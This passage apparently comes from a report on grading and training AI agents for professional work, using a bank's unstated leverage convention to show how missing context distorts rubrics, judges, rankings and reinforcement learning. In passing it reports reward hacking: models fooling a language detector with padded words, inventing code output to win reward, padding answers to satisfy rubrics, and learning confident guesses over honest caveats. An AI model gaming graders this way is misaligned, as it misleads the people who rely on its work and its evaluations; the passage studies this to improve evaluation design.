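The kind of missing context narrows the choice.

| Missing context | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| A restriction on what the agent may open, change or send | In the request |
| A standard that the whole profession shares | Nowhere, since the agent should know it |
| A firm convention that is visible in past work | In the files if finding it is part of the test, otherwise in the request |
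| An agreement with a client | In an email or note, or with a simulated client |
| A reason that only one person knows | With a simulated colleague, after the author has asked that person |
| A fact that nobody can now establish | Nowhere, and the agent should state an assumption |

Restrictions belong in the request because agents seldom ask about them and a mistake can do harm. Huang and colleagues advise users to say which data an agent may open, what it may do with the data and which changes need approval. Permission to read a report, for example, should be separate from permission to open the records behind it. They base this advice on their results but haven't tested it.

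Measurement mainly requires that every agent face the same conditions, which is easiest with a detailed request or a fixed bundle. If the task includes a simulated colleague, the developer should use the same model in that role for every agent, repeat the runs, and check some conversations for information the colleague gave away too early. A detailed request is enough to compare how well two models analyse credit. But a bank that wants to know whether an agent could take over an analyst's work needs the bundle or the simulated colleague, because the analyst's job includes finding out how the bank does things.

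Training needs variety more than strict comparability, because the model may learn habits from the form of the task. If every request is complete, the model has no reason to look for more context or ask for it. If the important file always stands out, the model can learn to look for files that stand out. A simulated user who volunteers information creates a similar problem, because the agent earns the same reward while asking less. Jain and Sandhu warn about this, though they didn't train a model to confirm it. They estimate that simulated users for 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each would cost about $1,100 with the cheapest model that met their standard and $3,600 with a slightly more faithful one.

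Some evidence suggests that training on bundles also improves performance on tasks in other forms. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on work from their simulated organisations. Its average rubric score on 79 tasks from GDPval, which relies mainly on detailed requests, rose from 65.75 to 73.65. But the comparison is with the model before training, so some of the gain may come from imitating the stronger model that produced the demonstrations.

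A sensible training set would include the same piece of work in several forms. In some, the request would state the cash convention. In others, the model would have to infer it from old memos or ask the manager, or would have no way to find it. The model would therefore have to check what information it has each time before choosing a ratio.

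## How omissions change which solutions graders accept

Wherever the analyst puts the cash convention, a person or a model has to grade the memos, including those from agents that had no access to the convention. In the simplest version of the task, none of the cash is customer deposits, so a careful outsider could defend either the gross ratio of 3.75 or the net ratio of 3.0.

### Sound, acceptable and passing deliverables

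Three sets of deliverables matter here:

- *S* contains the deliverables that are sound given everything the agent saw.
- *F* contains the deliverables that the original firm or client would accept.
- *G* contains the deliverables that the grader passes.

The two grading errors are then

$$\text{false rejections}=S\setminus G,\qquad \text{false acceptances}=G\setminus F$$

where $S\setminus G$ means everything in *S* that is not in *G*. A false rejection is a sound deliverable that the grader fails. A false acceptance is a deliverable that the grader passes although the firm would have sent it back.

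A false rejection fails a sound solution, and a false acceptance passes one the firm would not approve. A grader can't always avoid both. The gross memo is sound, but the bank would return it, so the grader makes one of these errors whether it passes or fails the memo. The analyst can prevent this only before grading, by putting the convention where the agent can find it. A memo that ignores the convention is then also unsound, and the grader can fail it without making either error.

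The rubric the analyst wrote from the original memo can produce both errors on the same task. It gives 5 points for keeping the borrower off the list, 3 for a ratio of 3.0, 1 for citing the limit and 1 for correct inputs.

| Memo (invented) | Sound? | Would the bank accept it? | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net debt, 48/16 = 3.0, not listed | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Gross debt, 60/16 = 3.75, listed | Yes | No | 0.2 |
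| Gross debt over last year's earnings, 60/20 = 3.0, not listed | No | No | 0.9 |
| Net debt with a division error, 48/16 = 3.6, listed | No | No | 0.2 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, this rubric fails a sound memo and passes one that used earnings from the wrong year. It also doesn't distinguish the sound gross memo from one with a division error. The rubric defects listed in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) include scoring on context that the prompt doesn't contain, such as a jurisdiction or an audience.

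### How the grader's rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt the watchlist task many times. Agent X writes a sound memo in 80% of attempts but uses net leverage in only 10%. Agent Y writes a sound memo in 50% and uses net leverage in 90%. Nothing in the request or the accounts points to net leverage, so the choice depends mostly on each agent's defaults and can reasonably be treated as independent of whether the memo is sound. The share of memos that are both sound and based on net leverage is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% for X and 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% for Y.

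| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, net leverage | 8% | 45% |
| Sound, gross leverage | 72% | 5% |
| Unsound | 20% | 50% |
| **Score if the grader requires net** | **8%** | **45%** |
| **Score if the grader accepts either** | **80%** | **50%** |

The stricter grader ranks Y far ahead of X, while the more lenient one ranks X far ahead. The sound gross memos, which make up 72% of X's attempts and 5% of Y's, account for the whole reversal. The strict rule wrongly rejects them, and the lenient rule wrongly accepts them.

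A real grader might pass some gross memos and fail others. If it passes a fraction *g* of the sound ones, X scores 0.08 + 0.72*g* and Y scores 0.45 + 0.05*g*. The scores are equal when *g* is about 0.55, so a modest change in the grader's tolerance near that point can change which agent comes first.

Which ranking is more useful depends on how the bank would use the agent. A bank that explains its conventions to new staff should prefer X, because 80% of X's memos would be sound once the bank told it to subtract cash. A bank that would send only the original request would get more usable memos from Y.

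Collecting tasks from many firms makes the ranking more reliable, but the scores are still too low. If half the tasks came from banks that use gross leverage and half from banks that use net, strict graders would give X an average of 40% and Y 25%. X is ahead again, which is correct if soundness is what matters, but both scores are half what they would be if graders judged only soundness. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when many tasks come from one firm or from authors who share a habit.

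Independence also fails if the files reveal the convention, because a careful agent would be more likely than a careless one both to read the accounts correctly and to notice how old memos treated cash.

### Which error each kind of grader tends to make

| Grader | What it compares the memo with | Likely error on a sound gross memo |
|---|---|---|
| The author | The bank's practice, which the author may think is obvious | False rejection |
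| An expert from another bank | The request, the accounts and the expert's own habits | False acceptance if the expert's bank uses gross leverage |
| A model judge with the gold deliverable | The original memo | False rejection |
| A model judge without it | The request and general knowledge | False acceptance |

The entries for human graders are inferences from what each person knows. An outside expert could also make the opposite error and fail a net memo because the expert's own bank does it differently.

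*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on model judges. It describes how Meta builds coding benchmarks from changes its engineers have already made. The agent receives the title and summary of a change and works from the code as it stood before. GPT-5.5 then scores the agent's version from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the engineers' version, which serves as the gold deliverable. The pass mark is between 60 and 80, depending on the benchmark.

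On one set of about 50 tasks, four models passed 64–73% of the time under this judge. When the judge saw only the task description and the agent's code, their pass rates rose to 90–100%. When the researchers gave the judge the solution to a different task as the reference, it passed nothing. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the gold deliverable. Some of the extra passes without it may be sound work that the comparison had wrongly failed, rather than false acceptances.

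A spreadsheet experiment in *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. One judge applied two rubrics to the same completed workbooks. It passed 42.6% of the wrong outputs with a rubric written from the request and the source workbook, and 29.5% with a rubric built with help from the gold workbook. The second rubric also came from a more elaborate process, so the difference can't all be attributed to the gold workbook. An output was counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched the gold workbook, so a sound alternative below that threshold would also be counted as wrong.

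Model judges also make mistakes unrelated to missing context. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required output in Chinese, but the judge accepted English because it matched the user's prompt. Another judge failed an answer that described the right filter because it didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, although the rubric didn't require it to.

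### Five wrong verdicts in Benchmark Factory

Shahidi and colleagues also checked individual verdicts. They drew 30 tasks at random from their benchmarks and ran two models on each, which produced 58 gradable results. Engineers rated 40 of the judge's verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong.

The raters found five wrong verdicts, all of them failures. In each case, the task description omitted details that the engineers' version contained, such as the values in a fixed list of options or the priorities of certain items. The judge marked the agent down for getting these details wrong, though it had no way to know them. Most of the arguable verdicts followed the same pattern.

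Omissions caused these false rejections in tasks built from real work. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from 53% to 83%. Only one engineer rated each task, so nobody knows how often two engineers would have agreed. The raters also saw the judge's reasoning, so they may have accepted verdicts they would otherwise have questioned.

The benchmarks had already passed automatic checks, such as whether stronger models score higher than weaker ones. Shahidi and colleagues point out that these checks can't detect an omission that lowers every model's score by the same amount. If a task omits a list of values that no agent can guess, every agent fails it and the ranking doesn't change.

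Comparing work with a gold deliverable can also penalise useful additions. On two related benchmarks, agents that spent more effort wrote larger changes than the engineers had and lost marks on a check for staying within scope. That penalty is fair only if the additions were unwarranted, rather than improvements the engineers hadn't made.

Automated tests can cause the same problem as a judge can. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) summarises OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task asks for type information to appear in a diagram, but its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never names. In another, the description covers one bug while the tests also check fixes for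 others. OpenAI picked these tasks because they were hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

### No comparable audit of office work

No published audit appears to trace graders' wrong verdicts on memos, financial models or care plans to details missing from the request, and the most closely related studies examine other questions.

For *Claw-Eval* (2026), two people reviewed the rubrics for 180 tasks, most of them general rather than specialist. They checked whether each rubric matched the skill under test, covered the main conditions for success and relied on evidence the grader could see. They judged the vast majority of the rubrics adequate but did not assess the resulting grades. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in the expert-written rubrics for 3 of 45 finance questions.

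Hasanbeig and colleagues found that the gold deliverable itself can be wrong, which is more worrying. They had AI agents review 19 spreadsheet tasks where attempts by three models had led to a rubric change, and the agents judged the gold workbook wrong on 11. The rate is not typical, because the models' outputs had already cast doubt on these rubrics. But a judge that relies on a wrong gold deliverable will reject correct work, and adding context to the request wouldn't prevent that.

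For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues checked verdicts on office work by asking other experts how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to the human expert. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's deliverable better. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in about 29% the experts called the work bad or catastrophic. Single verdicts on professional work are therefore often contestable. But none of the four available ratings covers missing context, so the ratings don't show how often missing context was responsible.

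### When the gold deliverable is a competitor

Omitted context can also affect pairwise comparison, even though it needs no rubric. The gold memo's author knew the bank and the agent didn't, which can help or hurt the gold memo depending on what the judge knows.

A judge from the same bank, or from a bank with similar habits, would recognise the page references and the net ratio as the way to do the job. The agent's memo would look slightly unfamiliar even if its analysis were just as good. Judges may also recognise which memo a person wrote. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from GDPval's files but note that experts could still have guessed the source because, for example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person.

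A judge from outside the bank may instead mark the gold memo down for the bank's choices. The analyst wrote it for a manager who already knew why the bank subtracts cash from debt, so the memo doesn't explain this. It also lacks the forecast that the manager struck out. The agent's memo uses the more cautious ratio and warns that gross leverage would rise to 60/12, or 5.0, if earnings fell by a quarter. The judge could reasonably prefer the agent's memo, even though the bank would have sent it back.

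A 50% win rate could therefore mean that the agent's memos are as good as the analyst's, or that half the judges work at banks that use gross leverage and each judge prefers the ratio their own bank uses.

Missing context probably wasn't the main reason that models lost in GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' written reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions that were in the request, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. It is less clear whether missing context caused the formatting errors, since they include both visible defects, such as black squares in PDFs, and departures from a style the expert expected.

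### What GDPval's agreement figures can show

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and its automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The measure gives partial credit for near misses. With each grader's verdict *H* scored 1, 0.5 or 0 as before, agreement on a deliverable is the average over pairs of graders of

$$1-|H_1-H_2|$$

If one expert calls a tie and another calls a win, they count as half in agreement. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 70.8% is better than chance but moderate. The gap of about five points between the two figures suggests that the automated grader is a passable substitute for an expert. It does worse on OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own work.

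Missing context may explain some of the remaining disagreement, with each expert filling the gaps from a different firm's habits, but the figures aren't enough to establish this. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose deliverables are easy to tell apart from an expert's. When two deliverables are close in quality, experts will disagree even if they know everything about the job. They may also weigh accuracy against presentation differently.

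Two hypothetical panels of judges could each have average agreement of about 50% for different reasons. On the first, the two memos are equally good and every judge picks at random. On the second, half the judges always prefer net leverage and half always prefer gross. Telling the judges which ratio the bank uses should sharply raise agreement on the second panel and leave it unchanged on the first. Researchers could run this test on GDPval's public tasks if the experts who wrote them supplied the missing context.

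Judges can agree with each other even when a task leaves out context they need. If every judge came from a bank that uses gross leverage, they would all pass the memo that uses gross leverage, even though the bank in the task would not accept it.

### The same penalty for sound and unsound work

Grading errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because the model changes in response to each verdict. The common method described earlier, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, is called GRPO. In its simplest form, attempt *i* receives an advantage of

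$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

where *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the watchlist task. Three are sound and use net leverage, four are sound and use gross leverage, and three contain errors. A grader that requires net leverage passes 30% of the attempts.

| Attempts | Advantage if the grader requires net | Advantage if it accepts either |
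|---|---|---|
| 3 sound, net | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 4 sound, gross | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 with errors | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Under the strict grader, a sound memo that uses the wrong convention receives the same penalty as a memo based on misread accounts. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which increases the size of every advantage but leaves those two penalties equal.

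Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain how such errors weaken the signal. If errors depend only on whether an attempt deserves to pass, they multiply the useful signal by

$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of undeserving attempts that pass and ρ⁻ is the share of deserving attempts that fail. If the developer wants to reward soundness, the strict grader wrongly fails four of the seven sound memos and passes no unsound ones, so *J* is 1 − 0 − 4/7, or 0.43. Being sound raises an attempt's average advantage by 0.43 instead of 1.

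But these errors are systematic, since they all fall on memos that use gross leverage. Among sound memos, switching from gross to net leverage raises the advantage by 1.0. In this group, training pushes harder towards the bank's private convention than towards correct analysis.

If none of the attempts uses net leverage, every reward and every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. AM-Bench's undisclosed restrictions would have this effect, since no run succeeded under them. Training can therefore teach a convention only if the model sometimes follows it by chance.

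### Experiments with graders that reject sound work

In a controlled experiment, a model learned an arbitrary requirement from rewards alone. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one condition, the grader failed every answer written in English, even if it was correct. The models were not told this rule, and at first the grader rejected nearly all correct answers. A model from the Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 learned to fool the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words.

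Both models improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct grader. Like the bank's convention, the language rule is unstated and unrelated to whether the answer is sound, and the model can satisfy it after finding it by chance. The comparison is limited because the language rule was the same for every sum, while the conventions behind professional tasks vary from firm to firm. If requests don't identify the firm or its practice, the model can't learn when to use which ratio, and the errors will look more like random noise.

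According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when training time is limited. False rejections that occur naturally also lower performance. In a mathematics study they review, a model trained with a checker that rejected some correct answers scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers corrected those verdicts.

Passing wrong answers can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 the grader was passing nearly everything, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. When the grader passed any response containing the word "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. A judge that lacks the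 gold deliverable and passes 90–100% of attempts risks the milder outcome, in which accuracy levels off, because almost every attempt receives the same reward.

Omissions also affect training on real coding tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined three GRPO runs on SWE-Gym. Of the 2,365 groups of attempts that taught the model anything, 461 (19.5%) came from tasks that the model sometimes solved but whose tests reject some valid solutions. The share falls to 12.2% when counting only flaws that two model families both confirmed.

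The researchers then removed the faulty checks and regraded the attempts that had scored zero. Of these 3,613 attempts, 706 now passed. Some may still be wrong, since a faulty check can also catch a genuine error. In one set of 29 tasks, there were 76 groups in which every attempt had originally failed. After regrading, 35 of those groups had at least one passing attempt, which the model could have learned from if it had passed the first time.

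### Experiments with flawed and expert-written rubrics

Training on rubrics written by experts can work well. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics improved from 23.4 to 52.0 on a held-out part of the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that in that study, incomplete rubrics reduced the gains gradually, while reversed rubrics, which rewarded the opposite of what they should have, drove the score down to 2.9.

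A missing convention could make a rubric either incomplete or reversed on one criterion. If the rubric has no criterion for how to treat cash, it is incomplete, but the model still learns to read accounts and cite the limit. If the rubric rewards net leverage and the model later works for a bank that uses gross leverage, that criterion is reversed. A collapse is unlikely because the criterion would be a small part of a long rubric.

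Rubrics appear to be better for training when their writer has access to the gold deliverable. Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics with and without reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on the rubrics written with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for the others. In medicine, any doctor should know much of what a reference answer adds. A bank's gold memo would also add the bank's private habits, and nobody has tested whether access to the reference still improves rubrics in that case.

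*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that expert rubrics train models well because their 10 to 40 criteria per prompt give detailed feedback, and because experts can adjust a task until strong models pass it less than half the time. The paper calls its comparison with model-written rubrics suggestive, since the models and training methods differed. Adjusting tasks this way carries a risk, because leaving a convention unstated is an easy way to make strong models fail.

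Leaving something out of a rubric does harm even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge. Other judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

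About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised padding or errors. The study shows that these changes occurred together but not that the imbalance caused them, and all its judges were models. Still, "don't pad it" is a standard that experts apply to every memo and seldom write down. A rubric that omits it would lead to false acceptances, and training would then produce more of them.

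### What training on office tasks might teach

None of these experiments trained an agent on professional tasks with a firm's conventions removed. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agent graders in work published up to September 2026, and the later SWE-Gym study concerns code. Any claim about the effect on office work is therefore an inference from the arithmetic and from related fields.

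Most plausibly, the model learns habits specific to the firms whose work it trained on. After enough tasks from banks that use net leverage, it would subtract cash from debt by default, even at banks that use gross leverage. Evaluators might not notice this if the test tasks came from the same firms.

Training could also discourage a model from stating its assumptions. A manager could use a memo that recommends listing the borrower unless the bank subtracts cash. But a grader that requires 3.0 and no listing gives that memo a reward of zero, the same as a memo that uses gross leverage and never mentions the choice. A memo that guesses net leverage without saying so gets 1. The model would learn that guessing confidently gets a higher reward than including an honest caveat, at least on conventions it can guess.

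A developer could test for both effects by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same rubrics, but stating each firm's conventions only in the first copy's requests. Both copies would then attempt work from firms that neither had seen, with only some requests specifying gross leverage. The results would show whether the second copy subtracted cash even when asked for gross leverage, or flagged its assumptions less often than the first.

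## Writing and checking rubrics when requirements are unstated

A rubric can include assumptions from its author's workplace even when the request is one sentence long. In the watchlist task, the criterion "Reports leverage of 3.0 times earnings" depends on the cash convention but doesn't mention cash. A grader who knows nothing about the bank can apply the criterion, and has no reason to suspect that the figure depends on a private habit.

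Good rubric-writing practice can make this harder to notice. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, required every criterion to contain all the information needed to score a response. This makes grading more consistent, but it also lets graders score a response without asking where the 3.0 came from.

### When an unstated criterion is fair

Rubrics need some criteria that the request doesn't state, because requests at work leave a lot out. In the urgent-care task from DAYJOB, Finley and colleagues require the agent to question the clinician's diagnosis, though the request doesn't ask for this. A doctor from another hospital should recognise the warning signs in the chart, and one who missed them would still understand why the work had failed.

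The 3.0 criterion has no such support. A credit analyst from another bank who reported 3.75 would be surprised to fail.

An unstated criterion is therefore fair if a competent outsider, given the request and the files, would agree, before seeing the rubric, that work that violates it is deficient. The outsider doesn't need to predict the criterion's wording. But a fair criterion can become unfair if the author makes it too specific. If the urgent-care rubric required one particular scan when several would do, it would fail doctors who had handled the case safely.

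The main argument for unprompted criteria is that they test judgement. If the request had told the agent to look for signs of a stroke, the task would mostly have tested whether it follows instructions. A rubric that covered only what the clinician asked for could also have passed GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, which deferred to the clinician.

The main argument against criteria for unstated requirements is that rubric authors can't reliably tell a professional standard from their own preference, as the surgeons who disagreed about stitches and dressings show. The two look the same once written down, and an author can defend almost any criterion by saying that an expert would know it. A criterion based only on preference can then wrongly reject acceptable work and distort an agent's score.

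Rubric writers could limit this problem by recording where each criterion comes from. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, proposes this for model-drafted rubrics. The draft would mark each criterion as a restatement of the task, the reference solution or the examiner's notes, or as an assumption that the examiner must confirm. In the watchlist rubric, the limit of 3.5 comes from the request, and accurate inputs are a professional standard. The ratio of 3.0 and the recommendation come only from the gold deliverable, yet they are worth 8 of the 10 points.

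### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* sorts rubric defects into nine categories developed from expert critiques of 85 rubrics.

| Defect | What is wrong | Watchlist example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Depends on words that nobody has defined | "The memo is suitably cautious" |
| Ungrounded verification | Asks for a factual check without an answer or a source | "The ratio is correct" |
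| Non-atomic | Combines requirements that need separate marks | "Gives the ratio, cites the limit and fits on one page" |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the prompt requires | Nothing checks the one-page limit |
| Rigid | Demands one method or format when several would do | "Uses net leverage" |
| Redundant | Scores the same thing twice | "Reports 3.0" and "States that leverage is three times earnings" |
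| Hackable | Rewards something easy to inflate | "Mentions at least five risks" |
| Misaligned | Grades the wrong objective or assumes context that the prompt lacks | "Counts the deposits as cash, as agreed last year" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives too many points to secondary requirements | Accurate inputs earn only 1 point in 10 |

Misaligned and rigid criteria are the most relevant to unstated context. The 3.0 criterion is misaligned because it assumes a bank's practice that the request never describes, and rigid because it accepts only one of two standard methods.

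The guide's rules allow a rubric to be strict where the prompt requires it or where a reader can reasonably infer the requirement from the prompt. Author and reviewer may still disagree about what is reasonable to infer. For a task with a large set of reference files, the rules should also allow strictness based on reasonable inferences from those files. The rules also treat penalising reasonable caveats as a defect, so a rubric is defective if it gives no credit to a memo that recommends listing "unless the bank subtracts cash".

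Defects can be hard to spot even when the categories are known. The researchers planted known defects in 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them from the task instruction and the rubric. The model was right 56.7% of the time. It caught every misaligned rubric, but two-thirds of the rubrics it called misaligned had a different defect or none. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

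A statistical classifier identified the defect in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics. It used 17 measurements, including how essential a panel of five simulated experts considered each criterion. But it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which the author of a new rubric can't do. It also often confused misaligned rubrics with rigid ones.

The panel's opinion could still help an author. If $n$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is

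$$\mathrm{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio runs from −1, when no expert calls the criterion essential, to 1, when all of them do. If one of five experts thought a memo had to report 3.0, the ratio would be (1 − 2.5)/2.5, or −0.6. A model creates the simulated experts from the task instruction alone, so their ratings can't account for the bank's habits. A low ratio for a heavily weighted criterion is therefore a sign that the author may be relying on private context.

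In 10 of the 48 rubrics that the researchers could score this way, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to have heavier weights. The researchers treat this as a weighting defect, and it often may be. But some of the experts who wrote the rubrics may have known something about the work that the panel couldn't know.

### Testing a rubric on attempts that differ

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that reading a rubric isn't enough to validate it, because its faults only show up against real attempts. Their system, RubricCraft, uses AI agents in four roles:

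1. Solvers attempt the task, ideally with different models and settings so that their work varies.
2. A grader marks each attempt against each criterion and gives its evidence.
3. An analyser looks for four patterns in the verdicts. A criterion is unfair if attempts that do what the task intends still fail it, and uncheckable if the evidence can't settle the verdict. A criterion that gives every attempt the same verdict may be redundant, though some safety requirements are worth keeping anyway. The rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers.
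4. A fixer rewrites, adds, merges or deletes criteria. The loop then repeats until the rubric passes or the budget runs out.

In one invented example, a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unmodified. One attempt uses formulas. A second pastes in the same numbers, which won't update when the data changes, but gets the same score. A third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't make clear whether that counts as a modification. The fixer would add a criterion about formulas and clarify the one about other sheets.

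The new criterion about formulas also covers something the user never mentioned. It's fair because most people who ask for totals in a spreadsheet expect them to update. But a difference between attempts shows only that the solvers had a choice, not which choice the rubric should require.

Suppose the solvers write eight watchlist memos, six using gross leverage and two using net. The six gross-leverage memos fail the 3.0 criterion, and the analyser must decide whether the memos or the criterion is at fault. It should call the criterion unfair if it goes by the request, but if it trusts the gold memo, it may keep the criterion and leave the agent to guess which measure to use.

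Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks, with one attempt per task in the main run. Its rubrics passed fewer wrong workbooks than simpler rubrics written from the request and source workbook. They also failed none of the 190 workbooks that the benchmark's own checker had passed, while the simpler rubrics failed 2.6% of them. RubricCraft's first drafts did about as well before any repair, so with a single attempt, the gains came from how the system writes rubrics, which includes seeing how the gold workbook differs from the source workbook.

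Using attempts from three models exposed other faults and led to changes in 29 rubrics, including 20 that had not been changed when using the single attempt. AI reviewers checked 19 of those 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. Some of the harmful changes made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. If all three models preferred gross leverage, that would look like the same kind of mistake to the bank.

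### Editing responses to test a criterion

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) decide whether a proposed criterion is worth having by checking whether it improves responses. Both of their tests rely on a model to compare responses.

In the first test, a model writes a response that meets every criterion, including the new one. It then edits the response as little as possible so that the edited version fails only the new criterion. If the comparing model prefers the original, the new criterion passes.

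This test is too easy to pass, because the edit can damage the response in other ways. In the paper's example, the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the new criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. The edit removes both steps and leaves only the answer. The comparing model then prefers the original because it gives reasons, whether or not a good answer needs two steps.

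In the second test, a model writes the best response it can that breaks the new criterion, then edits it to comply. For the prime question, a good one-step response is that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the comparison is a tie and the criterion fails. Yang and colleagues add a criterion to the rubric only if it passes both tests.

They also checked whether comparing responses works better than comparing rubrics directly. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models to pick the better version. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time from the text of the rubrics and 91% of the time from responses written to satisfy them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. Both models did worse than chance when they read only the rubrics, presumably because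 an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough.

Accuracy at choosing the better of two responses, averaged over nine test sets, was 79.24% with rubrics from the full method, 76.11% when the method's second test was left out, and 71.07% with rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. The test sets cover chat, mathematics, code and similar questions, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on memos or financial models.

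Nobody has used these tests to separate fair unstated criteria from private ones, but the second test seems well suited to it. For the watchlist task, a model would write the best memo it could with gross leverage, then edit it to use net leverage. A comparing model given only the request and the accounts has no reason to prefer the edited memo, so the criterion should fail. If the bundle also contains the bank's earlier memos, a careful comparing model should prefer the edited memo, and the criterion should pass.

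In the urgent-care task, the model would take the best response that approves the discharge and edit it to question the diagnosis. A comparing model with medical knowledge and access to the chart should prefer the edited version, but one that deferred to the clinician, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, might reject a criterion that protects the patient. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparing model can misjudge responses whose quality it can't verify.

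### What expert reviewers agree on

Most developers rely on experts to check rubrics. For their OfficeTown benchmark, Wei and colleagues had 71 experts review 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, which a language model had drafted. The experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about 12 for every 100.

The instructions covered much of what matters for unstated context by requiring reviewers to consider whether the input files were sufficient, whether a criterion lacked evidence and whether other solutions were valid. If reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to judge something, Wei and colleagues recorded that instead of treating it as approval. But the total covers every kind of problem, from unclear wording to missing evidence, so it doesn't show how many criteria required something an agent couldn't know.

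The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Expert feedback is linked to 394 of the tasks, and only models reviewed the other 12. Wei and colleagues adapted tasks and rubrics after the review without further human checks, so a late edit could have brought back a problem that a reviewer had removed.

PRBench is larger, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria by 182 professionals. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who hadn't written the tasks whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and the experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are professionally sound, but it doesn't show whether someone could have worked them out from the request.

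The 3.0 criterion could pass such a review because it's clear, its arithmetic is right, and leverage is relevant to the decision. A reviewer could agree with it and still have written 3.75 in their own memo, since it's much easier to recognize a sensible criterion than to think of it unprompted.

PRBench's published sample rubric, on how a bank keeps enough liquid assets under stress, has very specific criteria. One is worth 10 points for naming all four steps on a list, and another is worth 7 for putting two kinds of borrowing in the right order. A treasury expert could confirm that both are sound banking. The expert would have to answer the question before seeing the rubric to find out whether an outsider would have included the same steps and ordering.

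Suppose ten credit analysts from other banks each write a watchlist memo and then review the rubric. Nine might approve the 3.0 criterion, although only four had used net leverage in their memos. Expert agreement would be 90%, but fairness to the agent depends on the share of analysts whose own memos met the criterion, which is only 40%.

A simpler version would ask the experts only to list what a good memo must contain. But experts leave out what seems obvious to them, so a criterion missing from their lists isn't necessarily unfair. The developer could then describe a memo that breaks the criterion and ask the experts whether it would be wrong. Most analysts would probably call a memo wrong if its figures didn't match the accounts, but not if it used gross leverage.

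Experts can also approve a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts apply the criteria for 101 tasks. Agreement between the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Five repairs

Once an author knows that a criterion depends on missing context, there are five ways to repair the task or its rubric.

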